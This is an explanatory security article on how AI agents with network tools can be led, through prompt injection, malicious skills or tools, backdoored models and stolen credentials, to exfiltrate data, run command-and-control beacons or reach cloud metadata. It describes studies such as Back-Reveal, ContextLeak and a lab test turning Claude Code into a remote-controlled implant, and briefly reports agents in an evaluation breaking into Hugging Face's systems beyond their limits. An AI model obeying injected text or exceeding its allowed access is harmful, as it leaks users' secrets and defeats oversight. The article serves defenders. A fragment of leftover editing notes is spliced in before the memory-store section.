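# Command-and-control beacons, webhook exfiltration and cloud metadata attacks on AI agents with tool access

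## How an AI agent comes to send requests against its owner's interest

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to act on a user's behalf. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers and maintain servers, which nearly always involves contacting other machines. Security engineers call the traffic that leaves a machine or network *egress*. Most of an agent's egress is harmless, such as a search query, a page download or a message to a team's chat channel. But an agent can use the same tools to send a password to a stranger, collect instructions from one, or obtain the credentials of the cloud machine it runs on.

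*Webhook exfiltration* is the unauthorised sending of data out of a system to a webhook, a URL that accepts data from other programs. *Command and control* (C2) is the channel through which an attacker instructs a compromised system and receives results, and a *beacon* is a repeated outbound check-in that the system makes to request instructions. A *metadata attack* targets the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine that gives programs on the machine information about it and temporary credentials. Ordinary malware used all of these methods before anyone deployed agents, and defenders' terms for them date from that time. With an agent, an outsider may not need to install malware, because placing text where the agent will read it can be enough to make it send such requests.

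### From a tool call to a network request

A language model only takes in and puts out text. It has no network connection of its own, and a program around it, which developers often call the harness, does everything else. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an article and supplies the link. The harness places the message in the context window (the text that the model processes at one time), along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request that software carries out. In this case, it contains the name of a page-fetching tool and the article's address. The harness sends a request for the article over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and adds the article it receives to the context window. The model then produces either another tool call or an answer.

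*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, describes this cycle under its usual name, ReAct (for "reasoning and acting"), and lists OpenAI's Assistants API, Claude's computer-use features and the LangChain framework among the systems built on it. It also notes that many assistants automatically preview any URL in the conversation without a tool call, so a request can go out before the model has produced anything.

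The request has the same access as the harness that sends it. If the harness runs on a developer's laptop, the request comes from the laptop's address, and the harness can usually read any file that the developer's account can read. If it runs on a server inside a company's cloud network, the request comes from inside that network and may reach machines that refuse outside connections. The harness may also attach an API key or a logged-in session, and the receiving server then treats the request as coming from the owner of that key or session. The request doesn't record whether it originated from the user's own wish, a model error or a sentence that somebody planted in the article, and all three can produce the same bytes.

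### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that misuses its own permissions at someone else's prompting is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and the company gave it permission to write in its home directory so that it could save them. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

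Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who invoked it and the licence, with no way to state which one a given action relied on. He rejected a check on file names because the compiler would need to know every sensitive file, including those not yet created, and because some users had good reason to write to that directory. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's lasting remedy was the *capability*, a single token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would never use the company's licence to write to a file that a user had named.

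An agent has its owner's access to files, accounts and the network, and it takes in text from people who have none of that access. Lan and colleagues therefore classify the leaks in their study as confused-deputy attacks. Their harness, like most, puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the downloaded page into one continuous text, which they call context flattening. The model has only a limited ability to prioritize the user's words over the page's.

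An AI agent is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler. Its programmers could have rewritten the compiler to use the right authority for each file, because separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output. A language model processes the user's sentence and the page's sentence with the same machinery, so programmers can't mark where one authority ends and the other begins. Any firm separation has to come from the software around the model.

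Lan and colleagues also compare these attacks to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request, from its own network position, to an address the attacker chose. In classic SSRF, the attacker has to find a field that accepts an address and learn its format. Against an agent, a plain-language description can be enough, and the model fills in the format for whichever tools it has.

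### Routes to a hostile request

The best-documented route is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a vulnerability in the code editor Cursor that let an attacker write instructions in a public Git issue (a bug report on a shared code project) and make the agent send out files without the user's approval, including the developer's SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never communicates with the agent. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker's instructions appear in the user's message or the agent's standing instructions.

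Lan and colleagues describe a form of indirect injection they call *implicit*, in which the hostile text arrives through an automatic link preview. A page's title and description tags can contain instructions that a human reader never sees. The team built a small agent, put a secret in its context window, and asked it each time to summarise a page, while a server they controlled recorded any data it sent. Over 480 runs, the agent sent data out about 89 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the successful attacks passed checks that look only at the agent's final answer. The model, qwen2.5:7b, is small, its standing instructions covered only the tool format, and the secret was in plain view, so the 89 percent figure shows little about how often a leading model in a commercial product would comply. The 95 percent figure is likely to generalise better, because an agent can write a perfectly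 good summary while sending a request in the background.

Lee and colleagues analyzed eight widely used coding agents by intercepting the messages between agent and model and by reading or reverse-engineering the code. All eight had at least one path by which an outsider's text could reach the model. The researchers withheld the products' names because they were still disclosing the faults to the vendors, so readers cannot check which faults remain.

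A second way to attack an agent is through a malicious skill or tool. A *skill* is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads to do a task, and an *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. An attacker might publish a calendar tool whose description directs the model to include the contents of private files in each call. The harness loads that description into the context window. Lee and colleagues found that all eight agents were open to this kind of attack. All eight also loaded rule files (standing instructions for the agent) from the project folder, seven of them without notifying the user, so a copied project can have the same effect as a malicious tool. Code in a skill runs like any other program, so it does not depend on the model's compliance.

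A backdoored model has been trained, or had its training tampered with, so that a trigger brings out hidden behaviour. For instance, a coding model from a public repository could work normally until a certain company's name appeared in a file, then produce tool calls that send the file to an outside server. Searching web pages and tool descriptions for hostile instructions would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the model itself.

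Attackers can also steal an agent's credentials. Agents commonly keep the keys to their tools in configuration files. PromptRiskDB, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the firm Backslash Security in which Cursor used an MCP tool to read a web page containing instructions to run a command that would send those files out. Cursor asks the user before it runs the command, which may stop the attack. A thief who obtains the keys can use the agent's accounts from anywhere, so the traffic need not cross the owner's network.

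The remaining route involves no attacker. An agent can exceed its limits while pursuing its task, as in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Filters that look for known hostile addresses do little to prevent this, because the destination may be a reputable site.

### Credentials in, data out, orders in

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a numbered catalogue of techniques that intruders use. It includes all three threats, and defenders label their alerts with its numbers.

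| Threat | Place in an attack | ATT&CK tactic | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata access | Credentials in | Credential Access | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) |
| Webhook exfiltration | Data out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Webhook (T1567.004) |
| Beacon | Orders in | Command and Control | Web Protocols (T1071.001); Web Service: Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002) |

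Access to a cloud machine's metadata service can give an attacker credentials to use elsewhere. According to MITRE, anyone who can access the machine can query the service, usually through a program already running there or an SSRF flaw in a public-facing web proxy. An AI agent on the machine can provide either route, because it is a program running there and outsiders can influence which addresses it requests.

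Webhook exfiltration sends data out by a path separate from the attacker's main channel. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2023) lists Discord, Slack and webhook.site, a request-capture service, as places where anyone can create an address to receive the data. Traffic to a popular collaboration service blends in with a company's existing traffic, and encryption hides its contents in transit.

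A compromised system uses beacons to receive an attacker's commands. The Web Protocols entry in MITRE's *Application Layer Protocol* (2020) describes commands, and often their results, hidden in ordinary web traffic. Attackers can also pass commands and results through a legitimate site. MITRE's examples of how a compromised system might return results this way are posting a forum comment, updating a shared document, and opening a pull request (a proposed change to a software project). Malware that opened pull requests would stand out on most office computers, but a coding agent may open several a day as part of its assigned work.

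A full intrusion could use all three techniques. The attacker could open a database with credentials stolen through a metadata attack, send its contents to a webhook and stay in contact through a beacon. Many attacks need only one of these. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the secret was already in the context window, so a single outbound request was enough to leak it.

MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" and "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration" among its additions. The second covers the kind of theft that Backslash demonstrated. These entries classify an attack by the part of the agent involved, while the ATT&CK entries in the table classify it by the traffic or the target, so one leak can be labelled under both. The two catalogues are becoming less distinct, as MITRE's *Updates*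 (2026) announces AI-focused techniques in version 20 of ATT&CK.

### Four levels of network ability

How far an attack can go depends on the tools the agent has. The most basic network tool fetches a URL. The model chooses an address, and the harness sends a GET request (HTTP's ordinary method for reading a page) and returns the text. The address can contain data, in its path or after a question mark, which whoever runs the server can read, although developers tend to think of fetching as read-only access. The returned page can also contain instructions for the agent, so a fetch tool is enough for a small leak and a crude form of remote control.

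An agent that can choose the method and headers of its HTTP requests can do more than one with a plain fetch tool. It can send POST requests, which many webhooks expect and whose bodies can hold a whole document. It can also set headers, the labelled fields that accompany a request and often carry the key to an online service. Some metadata services answer only requests that include a particular header, so a plain fetch tool fails against them, but a tool that can set headers can succeed.

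If an agent drives a browser that holds the user's saved logins, its requests to mail, documents and internal sites go out as that user's. The agent can also type data into a form on a site that the company trusts. Because the browser runs the scripts on each page, a single click may set off dozens of requests that don't appear in any tool call.

With code execution or a shell, an agent can do nearly everything its operating-system account can do. It can read files and environment variables, where developers often leave keys, and it can use protocols other than HTTP. A program the agent starts may keep running after the agent has answered, and may contact an outside server every few minutes without further involvement from the model. The tool-call log then contains only the command that started the program, and the later requests are visible only in network traffic. Lee and colleagues ran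 arbitrary commands through five of the eight coding agents they tested and extracted data from across the user's machine through four, in every case without user action or approval.

An agent's settings can understate its network access. An agent with no web tool may still have an MCP server that posts messages or queries an outside database. The server sends those requests, perhaps from a different machine, where a filter on the agent's own traffic does not apply.

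## How data leaves through webhooks and ordinary web requests

Data can leave in any part of a web request that the sender fills in. The receiving server usually logs what arrives, so an attacker who runs the server, or has an address on someone else's server, only has to read the log. Even if the server returns an error page, it has already received the data.

### The parts of a request

An HTTP request has a method, an address, headers and sometimes a body. For example, a coding agent might report a finished test run to its team on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Slack's developer page *Incoming webhooks*, such a request uses the POST method and goes to an address on Slack's webhook host, with a header declaring that the content is JSON (a text format for structured data) and a body containing the message.

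In a web address, the host name identifies the server. A path follows it, often with a question mark and named values called query parameters. When someone searches for train times, the search words usually travel as a parameter. Servers tend to ignore parameters they don't recognise, and an attacker's server can return a normal page to a request that has a stolen key attached. Senders often convert the data to Base64 first, which writes every three bytes as four plain characters. Anyone can decode it without a key, but a filter that searches for the text of an email address will miss the encoded version. The host name can hold data too, because the agent's machine has to look it up through the domain name system before it connects. Attackers also use these lookups for remote control.

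A program can set most headers to any text and can add new ones. The body can hold the most data, and a file upload is a body divided into labelled parts, one of which contains the file.

HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, hides the path, parameters, headers and body from anyone watching the network, but they can generally still see the host name, the time and the amount of data. To read the rest, a defender needs either a proxy that decrypts the traffic or a harness that records each tool call before it goes out. Only the proxy can also read requests from programs left running in the background.

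### Counting requests and counting bytes

The secret part of an Amazon Web Services access key has 40 characters, which fit in any URL, so one request is enough to leak it. A 1 MB file takes about 670 requests if the agent has only a fetch tool and each URL carries 1,500 bytes of the file, which Base64 lengthens to 2,000 characters. An agent that can post a body can send the whole file in one request.

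An alert on bursts of requests would therefore catch the file leaving through a fetch tool but miss the same file in a posted body. An alert on large uploads would do the reverse. Neither would catch the key, which adds only a few dozen bytes to a single request. An attacker can also avoid a burst alert by spreading the 670 requests over two weeks. That is about 48 a day, and a research agent may fetch more pages than that in an afternoon. Adding up the bytes sent to each host over days is a better measure, since an agent that only reads a site should send it very little.

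MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration Over Webhook* (2025) leaves several settings to the defender and suggests no values for them. They include the upload size and entropy that count as abnormal, a list of approved applications, and the hours when legitimate webhook traffic should occur, such as during software deployments. Entropy measures how unpredictable a string of characters is, and it is high in encrypted or compressed data. Size and entropy thresholds suit bulk theft best, because a stolen 40-character string in a web address looks much like an ordinary session identifier or tracking code.

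### Webhooks and why their addresses are secrets

A webhook sends a message to a given URL when an event happens, so the receiving program doesn't have to keep checking for it. For example, a code host can send a message whenever a colleague changes some code. MITRE lists GitHub, which hosts code, and the project trackers Jira and Trello among the services that post updates this way. The chat service Discord also posts events, such as a purchase or a new authorisation, to a URL on the developer's own server.

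An incoming webhook is a URL that lets other programs post messages to a particular channel in a chat service. According to Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks*, the URL contains a secret and is specific to a single user and a single channel. Discord's *Webhook Resource* notes that posting requires neither a bot account nor authentication, so anyone who has the URL can post. Slack tells developers to keep these URLs out of public code, and it searches for and revokes leaked ones.

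A stolen webhook URL lets an outsider post messages that appear to come from a trusted program. If an agent reads that channel, the outsider can also put instructions for it there. Attackers who use a webhook to receive data must include their own URL in the malicious code or text. A defender who finds the URL can report it to the chat service, which can shut it down, although the attacker can create another in a minute or so.

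Companies can't just ban webhooks, because agents need them for legitimate work. Slack's *Webhook*, the documentation for a code package, lists sending a notification to a channel and starting a workflow as uses. An agent that monitors servers at night has to alert someone when one fails, and an agent that handles refunds may need to start an approval process in another system. The company's own Slack webhooks and an attacker's share a host name and differ only in the path, which encryption hides from the firewall. A firewall that permits the host therefore permits both. MITRE points out that firewall rules allowing these services may exist before an attack.

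An attacker can also make the victim's own online services send the data out. MITRE ATT&CK describes intruders who link their own environment to a victim's account so that the service automatically exports emails or chat messages. An agent with permission to change settings could set this up with a single tool call that registers a webhook. The data would then travel between two cloud providers without crossing the agent's network. MITRE therefore advises defenders to monitor the registration of new webhooks and flag those that point to domains outside the company.

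### Capture services, tunnels and paste sites

A request-capture service such as webhook.site gives any visitor a new URL and displays every request sent to it. Programmers use it to check what their software sends. A tunnel gives a program on a private computer a public address by relaying traffic through the tunnel company's servers, so an attacker can collect data on a laptop without renting a server. An agent that opens a tunnel on its own machine creates a different and arguably worse problem, because the tunnel lets outsiders in. A paste site stores text and returns a link to it. MITRE gives pastebin.com as the example and treats paste sites, cloud storage and code repositories as techniques separate from webhooks.

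| Destination | What the attacker receives | Ordinary use | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-capture service | Each request in full, including headers and body | Testing a webhook | Low outside development teams |
| Tunnel | Any traffic sent to a program on the attacker's computer | Showing an unfinished site; receiving test webhooks on a laptop | Moderate for developers |
| Paste site | A page of text, which strangers may also be able to read | Sharing code and error logs | Fairly low, although agents may need to read such pages |
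| Chat webhook | Messages in a channel the attacker controls | Notifying a team | High wherever the company uses that chat service |

Capture services are the easiest destinations to block, because any request to one is suspicious for most production agents. Outbound rules therefore commonly include lists of these services. But an attacker who is blocked from one can use a destination further down the table. For a coding agent, code repositories may be the hardest to block, since pushing code to them is part of the job.

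### Which coding agents ask before fetching

A user who sees a request before it goes out could in principle stop a leak. In 2025, Lee and colleagues checked whether eight coding agents give users that chance. Four had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and one of them fetched without asking. That agent put details of the user's system and the contents of open files into the model's context window by default, so hostile text on a web page could make it add any of that to a URL it fetched. It also read files outside the project folder without approval, so every file the user's account could read was exposed.

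The other products' approval prompts weren't always reliable. One agent always asked before using its own fetch tool, but let third-party extensions for the code editor decide whether their tools needed approval. Seven of the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools ran them without asking, including a web search extension from Microsoft. The same agent kept its approval setting in a project file that it could edit freely, so hostile text could direct it to turn approval off. Another agent relied on the model to specify in each command request whether the user needed to approve it, so text that influenced the model could also influence what it specified.

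The team reported 15 faults. Vendors fixed two of them under CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws, and dismissed some further findings as intended behaviour. The study shows that these paths existed, but doesn't measure how often a model would follow the hostile text. Because it withheld the product names and coding agents change quickly, it is more useful for deciding what to check than which product to avoid. Buyers should check whether every tool that can reach the network, including those from extensions, needs the user's approval first, and whether the agent can change that setting itself.

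Even a dependable approval prompt helps only if the user can judge the request. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, argue that users usually approve a tool such as "web search" as a whole, without seeing the individual URLs. Many interfaces also shorten long URLs, and the stolen data tends to be in the part they cut off.

### Back-Reveal: a leak that looks like a search

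Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal attack needs no hostile web page. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to plant a backdoor, then publishes it as a specialised assistant. For example, a livestreamer downloads the model and asks why the video stutters. The trigger might be the name of a streaming program together with the name of a streaming site, both of which occur naturally in such a question. The model then calls its memory tool, which returns the user's name, email address and location. Next, it sends a genuine web search alongside a request to the attacker's server, whose address resembles that of a documentation search. That request carries the user's details in a query parameter, encoded in Base64. The server replies with useful advice, and the user gets a good answer.

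The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this way. They chose three groups of users: livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. They tested each combination of model, user group and trigger length on 1,000 questions with a trigger and 5,000 without. Tool calls ran in a closed test environment on invented user data. The models made the memory call and then the outbound request in 94 to 99 percent of triggered cases. One-word triggers went off by mistake on about 1 percent of ordinary questions, and triggers of two or more words on at most 0.3 percent. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by 0.9 percent, too little for a user to notice.

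These activation rates mainly show that the training worked. A high rate is unsurprising because the attacker controls the training, and it doesn't measure how many people would install a model from an unknown publisher. However, the training took only about eight hours on four graphics processors.

Zhang and Pei also tested whether the server's reply could draw out more information. Many agents pass search results through a reranker, a model that sorts them by relevance, and then through filters that look for injected instructions. When the reply openly asked for the user's location and internet provider, it passed both the reranker and NeMo Guardrails in 40 percent of cases, and both the reranker and LLM Guard in 27 percent. When the reply instead mentioned facts that would lead the model to ask the user for those details, the rates rose to 87 and 81 percent. Both filters inspect incoming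 text, so these rates measure how often the attacker's text can enter the conversation. None of the defences tested examined the outgoing request, which carries the stolen data.

The paper's estimate of how much leaks over a long conversation is weaker. It puts the loss at about 7.8 of ten personal details after five turns if the user answers every question, and about 2.6 if the conversation has only an even chance of continuing usefully at each turn. Zhang and Pei call the first figure an upper bound, and they calculated it by multiplying success rates, without testing real users. Their printed formula gives only about 5 to 6.5 details for a user who answers every question, depending on the filter rate used. The finding that matters for defenders does not depend on this estimate. An agent that can both read private memory and make outbound requests needs only one step to get from reading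 the data to sending it out.

Zhang and Pei propose auditing the payload of each tool call for long opaque strings and for values that came from memory. They concede that applications encode parameters for many legitimate reasons, so flagging encoding alone would cause constant false alarms. Tracing where values came from avoids that problem, but the harness must record their origins.

### ContextLeak: a tool that asks for too much

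A malicious tool can obtain data more directly if the agent puts it in the tool call's arguments, the values that the model fills in, such as a city for a weather tool. Stealing the contents of an agent's context window this way takes three steps: the agent has to choose the tool, put the contents into the arguments, and run code that passes them to the attacker. Earlier research had covered the first and third steps. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the second.

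A language model, Qwen-3-8B, wrote names and descriptions for a malicious tool. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The reward was zero if the test agent ignored the tool. Otherwise, it grew with how closely the arguments the agent passed to the tool matched the agent's context. The descriptions that did well presented the tool as a normal first step for any task and the extra information as a technical requirement, without obvious commands. Training used 800 simulated users with tasks in ten areas, such as travel and finance, and the main test used 200 others.

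When the attack targeted the user's current request, an agent running on Qwen-3-8B chose the malicious tool for 92 percent of the simulated users and copied the request almost word for word. When the attack targeted the conversation history, the agent chose the tool 89 percent of the time, and the copy scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical. The list of the user's other tools leaked less completely. Six models not used in the training, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, chose the tool in 56 to 85 percent of cases when given the same tool descriptions.

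The test closest to real use involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and when it did, the arguments contained most of the targeted conversation. The rate may be lower because the model is more careful, or because Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from while the training had used three to five honest ones. Jia and colleagues found that the attack weakens as the number of honest tools grows. A 22 percent rate is still serious because a tool that stays installed gets another chance with every task.

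The malicious tool in these experiments was a harmless stand-in that sent nothing out. The figures therefore describe data reaching a tool's arguments, and the evidence for the last step, sending the data out, comes from earlier work. That step is small. If the tool runs on the attacker's MCP server, the data has left as soon as the agent makes the call. If it runs on the user's machine, its code can make a web request like any other program. The experiments also assume the user has already installed the tool, and getting it installed may be the attacker's main difficulty in practice.

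Scanning tool descriptions before installation did not help. Four detectors, one of them made specifically for MCP tools, each examined 200 malicious and 200 honest descriptions. They missed at least 97 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of the honest ones. Jia and colleagues also tested models trained to resist injected instructions. Two of these chose the malicious tool in only 6 to 10 percent of cases, but their base model picked the correct tool in just 18 percent of ordinary tasks, so the results are weak evidence about capable agents. Another option is to check the arguments an agent sends to a tool, but legitimate tools also need user data. A translation tool has to receive the whole text, and a scheduling tool may need to know what the user said earlier.

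### Email, tickets and pictures

Some tools that people don't think of as network tools can still send data. Lee and colleagues documented a case in one of the eight coding agents, whose chat window could draw diagrams from a text description and fetch web images to include in them. In the demonstration, the user asked the agent to retrieve a code project's issues, one of which contained hostile instructions. The agent read a settings file outside the project in which the user kept an API key, then wrote a diagram whose image address included the key. When the chat window drew the diagram, it sent the key to the researchers' server without prompting the user. A log of the agent's tool calls would contain two reads and no web request, because the chat window made the request. The vendor had already received a report of the flaw, and another group of researchers published it after the vendor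 issued a patch.

EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked in a similar way. Lee and colleagues describe how an attacker could put instructions in an email and exploit a fault in how the assistant displayed formatted text to send out sensitive information without the user noticing. Researchers found both flaws, and neither account reports a theft from a real victim. The flaws show that the risk isn't confined to coding tools.

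Email gives an agent an even simpler way to send data out if it may write to any recipient. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a post by the security company Trend Micro, warns that instructions hidden in a web page could make an agent mail its stored data to an attacker. Network traffic would show a connection to the company's own mail provider, as it does for any other message. Park's demonstration used a code runner instead of email. Researchers gave Pandora, an agent built for the test, a Word document with a hidden program inside. The agent ran the program, which sent data to an outside server, and then replied "Task complete", a message the program had supplied. Pandora had unrestricted internet access and could run any code, so the demonstration applies more to agents with both than to typical products.

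An agent can leak data through the tickets and chat messages it posts. If outsiders can read the place where it posts, such as a public bug tracker or a support ticket shared with a customer, they can read any secret in the post. If only colleagues can read it, a link in the post may still send the data out. Many chat and ticket systems fetch each new link to show a preview, which sends any secret in the link's address to the server the link names. That request comes from the chat company's servers, so it doesn't pass through a filter on the agent's own traffic. The harness can still check the message before posting it, but it has to check the recipient, who can read the channel, and where every link in the text points.

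## How a beacon works and how agents are controlled from outside

An attacker can steal a key with one outbound request, but controlling a machine takes many, because each instruction depends on the result of the last. The compromised machine therefore runs a beacon, which repeatedly contacts an outside address for instructions. With an AI agent, the beacon can be an ordinary program that the agent started, or the agent itself if it keeps reading from a place where an outsider can write.

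### The check-in cycle

In each cycle, the compromised machine checks in, usually with an identifier that lets the attacker tell it from other victims. The attacker's side replies with an instruction or, more often, with nothing to do. The machine carries out any instruction, sends back the result, and waits before checking in again.

Microsoft (2025) documented these steps in SesameOp, a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) that its incident responders found in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion. The intruders had been in the victim's network for several months. They used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom agents, as a mailbox for exchanging commands and results with the malware. At each check-in, the malware read the list of assistants in the intruders' account. An assistant labelled "SLEEP" pointed to a waiting time that the operator had set. One labelled "Payload"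 pointed to an encrypted instruction, which the malware fetched, deleted from the account and ran. It then posted the encrypted output and created an assistant labelled "Result" so that the operator would know to collect it.

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the account and found only a limited number of API calls, none of them to a language model. The malware's network connections resembled those of any program that uses OpenAI's services. OpenAI disabled the account and its key.

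The compromised machine starts the connection because the attacker usually can't. Firewalls and home routers block most incoming connections, since few office machines need them. They allow outbound web connections and the replies to them, so a beacon can send a request and receive an instruction in the reply. The machine may also have no fixed address for the attacker to connect to. A laptop's address changes when its owner takes it home, and a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) may exist for only a few minutes. The beacon only needs the address of the attacker's server or mailbox.

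An attacker worked around this limit in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), a tampered build of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The malicious code authorized the attacker's key for SSH logins to the developer's machine. That key would be of little use against a laptop behind a home router, so the code also opened an SSH connection from the laptop to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could get back in. It retried the connection about every 60 seconds, kept running after the developer closed the editor, and tried to set itself to restart after a reboot.

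The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords. Calum Hall, the head of Phorion, the security firm that found the malware, noted that an attacker can use such a list to decide which machines to go after first. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. The attacker could probably log in to far fewer machines, because the planted key works only if the machine's SSH service is running. On most Mac and Windows machines, the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn it on.

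Shortening the interval between check-ins gets an attacker's instructions to the machine faster but makes its traffic easier to notice. With one check-in a minute, an instruction waits 30 seconds on average, and the machine makes 1,440 requests a day. With one an hour, the average wait is half an hour, and the machine makes 24 requests a day. A tunnel that stays open delivers instructions at once, but a single connection that lasts for days is itself unusual.

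Researchers have found some of these arrangements in real intrusions and built others only in a laboratory. The last column of the table gives the destination a defender would see in the victim's network logs.

| Arrangement | Real or lab | Destination in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp, 2025 | Real | OpenAI's API |
| Tampered Claude Code extension, 2026 | Real | The attacker's own server |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills, 2026 | Real | Depends on the malware |
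| Claude Code taking jobs from a memory store, 2026 | Lab | Anthropic's API |
| Grok and Copilot as relays, 2026 | Lab | The assistant's website |
| DNS lookups out of a code sandbox, 2026 | Lab | A DNS server |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, 2026 | Real | A request-capture service, paste sites and Hugging Face itself |

### Skills that carry malware

An attacker can use a malicious skill to install a beacon, because the skill's code runs with the agent's permissions and doesn't need the model's cooperation. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* summarises a 2026 report by the security company Acronis, which found more than 575 malicious skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The skills posed as utilities and delivered trojans, cryptocurrency miners and information stealers.

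These three kinds of malware behave differently on a network. A trojan is malware disguised as useful software, and many trojans give the attacker remote control, which requires a beacon or an open connection. An information stealer collects passwords and browser sessions and may send them out once, with no need for further contact. A miner uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency and stays in contact with a server that assigns the work, so its traffic can resemble a beacon even though nobody is sending it commands. The figure of 575 counts packages and doesn't show how many people installed them or how many included remote control.

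As with any program an agent starts, the malware's check-ins would appear in network traffic but not in the tool call log. Filters that inspect the agent's prompts and answers would also miss them.

Acronis also investigated a case it called BOSSAI, in which one person used agents to attack others. The operator connected more than 10 AI models to tools for scanning and breaking into systems, and several of the tools ran without approval prompts. The operator assigned tasks and followed progress through the chat apps WeChat and LINE, and could run several operations at once. The activity involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand, and the collection of telephone data in Mexico. Because the agents belonged to the attacker, a victim would have seen scans and break-in attempts instead of beacons. The control channel looked like ordinary use, since many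 people give their agents tasks by chat.

### Claude Code taking orders from a memory store

` tag's surrounding notes, not in the prose.
- The article title remains the subject of its sentence, and "the authors of" doesn't appear, as the user asked.
- It is still one paragraph.
- I kept "do this work" because "read it" would wrongly imply that the agent read the SesameOp mailbox.
</guideline_check>

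<rewritten>
In SesameOp, the intruders had to write their own malware to read the mailbox. Darktrace, a British security company, showed in a lab test published in November 2026 that a coding agent already on the machine can do this work. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the test, which used memory stores, collections of text files on Anthropic's platform that let agents remember things between sessions.

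The researchers started from a machine they had already compromised, which stored the user's Claude credentials. They created a memory store with three files, for check-ins, jobs and results, and set up a background service that kept starting new Claude Code processes with confirmation prompts turned off. Each process recorded a check-in, read its job, carried it out and recorded the result. The operator then read the result and wrote the next job. The jobs were in plain English, so the operator could state an objective and leave the model to work out the commands.

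Claude Code completed an attack on a simulated company network in nine jobs. It mapped the network, found employee names and a password on an open file server, and worked out which account the password belonged to. It then used that account to list shared folders, downloaded a 1 GB file, and uploaded it in three pieces through Anthropic's file service. Once the agent was set up, every job and result passed through api.anthropic.com, which Claude Code contacts in normal use, so a firewall that blocks unfamiliar hosts would not have blocked this traffic.

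The test provides little evidence about how attackers get in, because the researchers began with control of the machine and a valid key. An attacker in that position could install conventional malware instead, but the agent is easier to conceal because it is approved software that connects to an approved address. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform, found no vulnerability in it, and had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, told Help Net Security that the memory feature is specific to Claude, but that OpenAI has an equivalent of the file upload. He also said that an ordinary API key gives access to memory stores, while credentials from the OAuth login system do not.

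Darktrace advises defenders to combine records of the processes an agent's harness starts with records of the network traffic those processes generate, and to compare both with the agent's usual behaviour. Warning signs include odd command-line arguments and an unusual ratio of data sent to the API to data received from it. Coding agents already send a lot of data, because each call to the model includes the conversation so far. A full context window of 200,000 tokens is roughly 800 KB of text, so the stolen 1 GB file equals about 1,250 such calls. For most developers, that much extra traffic within a day would stand out, but the traffic from a stolen password or a page of results would not.

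### Web assistants as relays

A provider can stop a SesameOp-style channel by closing the account behind it. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) shows that malware could communicate without an account through the public websites of two AI assistants, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot, which at the time answered visitors who hadn't logged in.

The attacker needs an infected machine and a web page they control. The malware opens the assistant's site in a hidden browser window and asks it to summarise the attacker's page, with information about the machine attached to the page's address. The assistant fetches the page from its own servers, which delivers the information to the attacker. The page contains an instruction, which the assistant includes in its summary, where the malware reads it. The researchers disguised their page as a fan site for Siamese cats. Their test program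 collected basic details about a machine, sent them out this way and received a harmless command that opened the calculator.

The infected machine never connects to the attacker's server. Its owner's logs show visits to Grok or Copilot, and the attacker's logs show visits from xAI or Microsoft. Both assistants had some safeguards, such as blocking obviously sensitive data, but the test still worked. Check Point reported its findings to both companies and recommended that providers require a login for web fetching and let business customers see which addresses their assistants visit.

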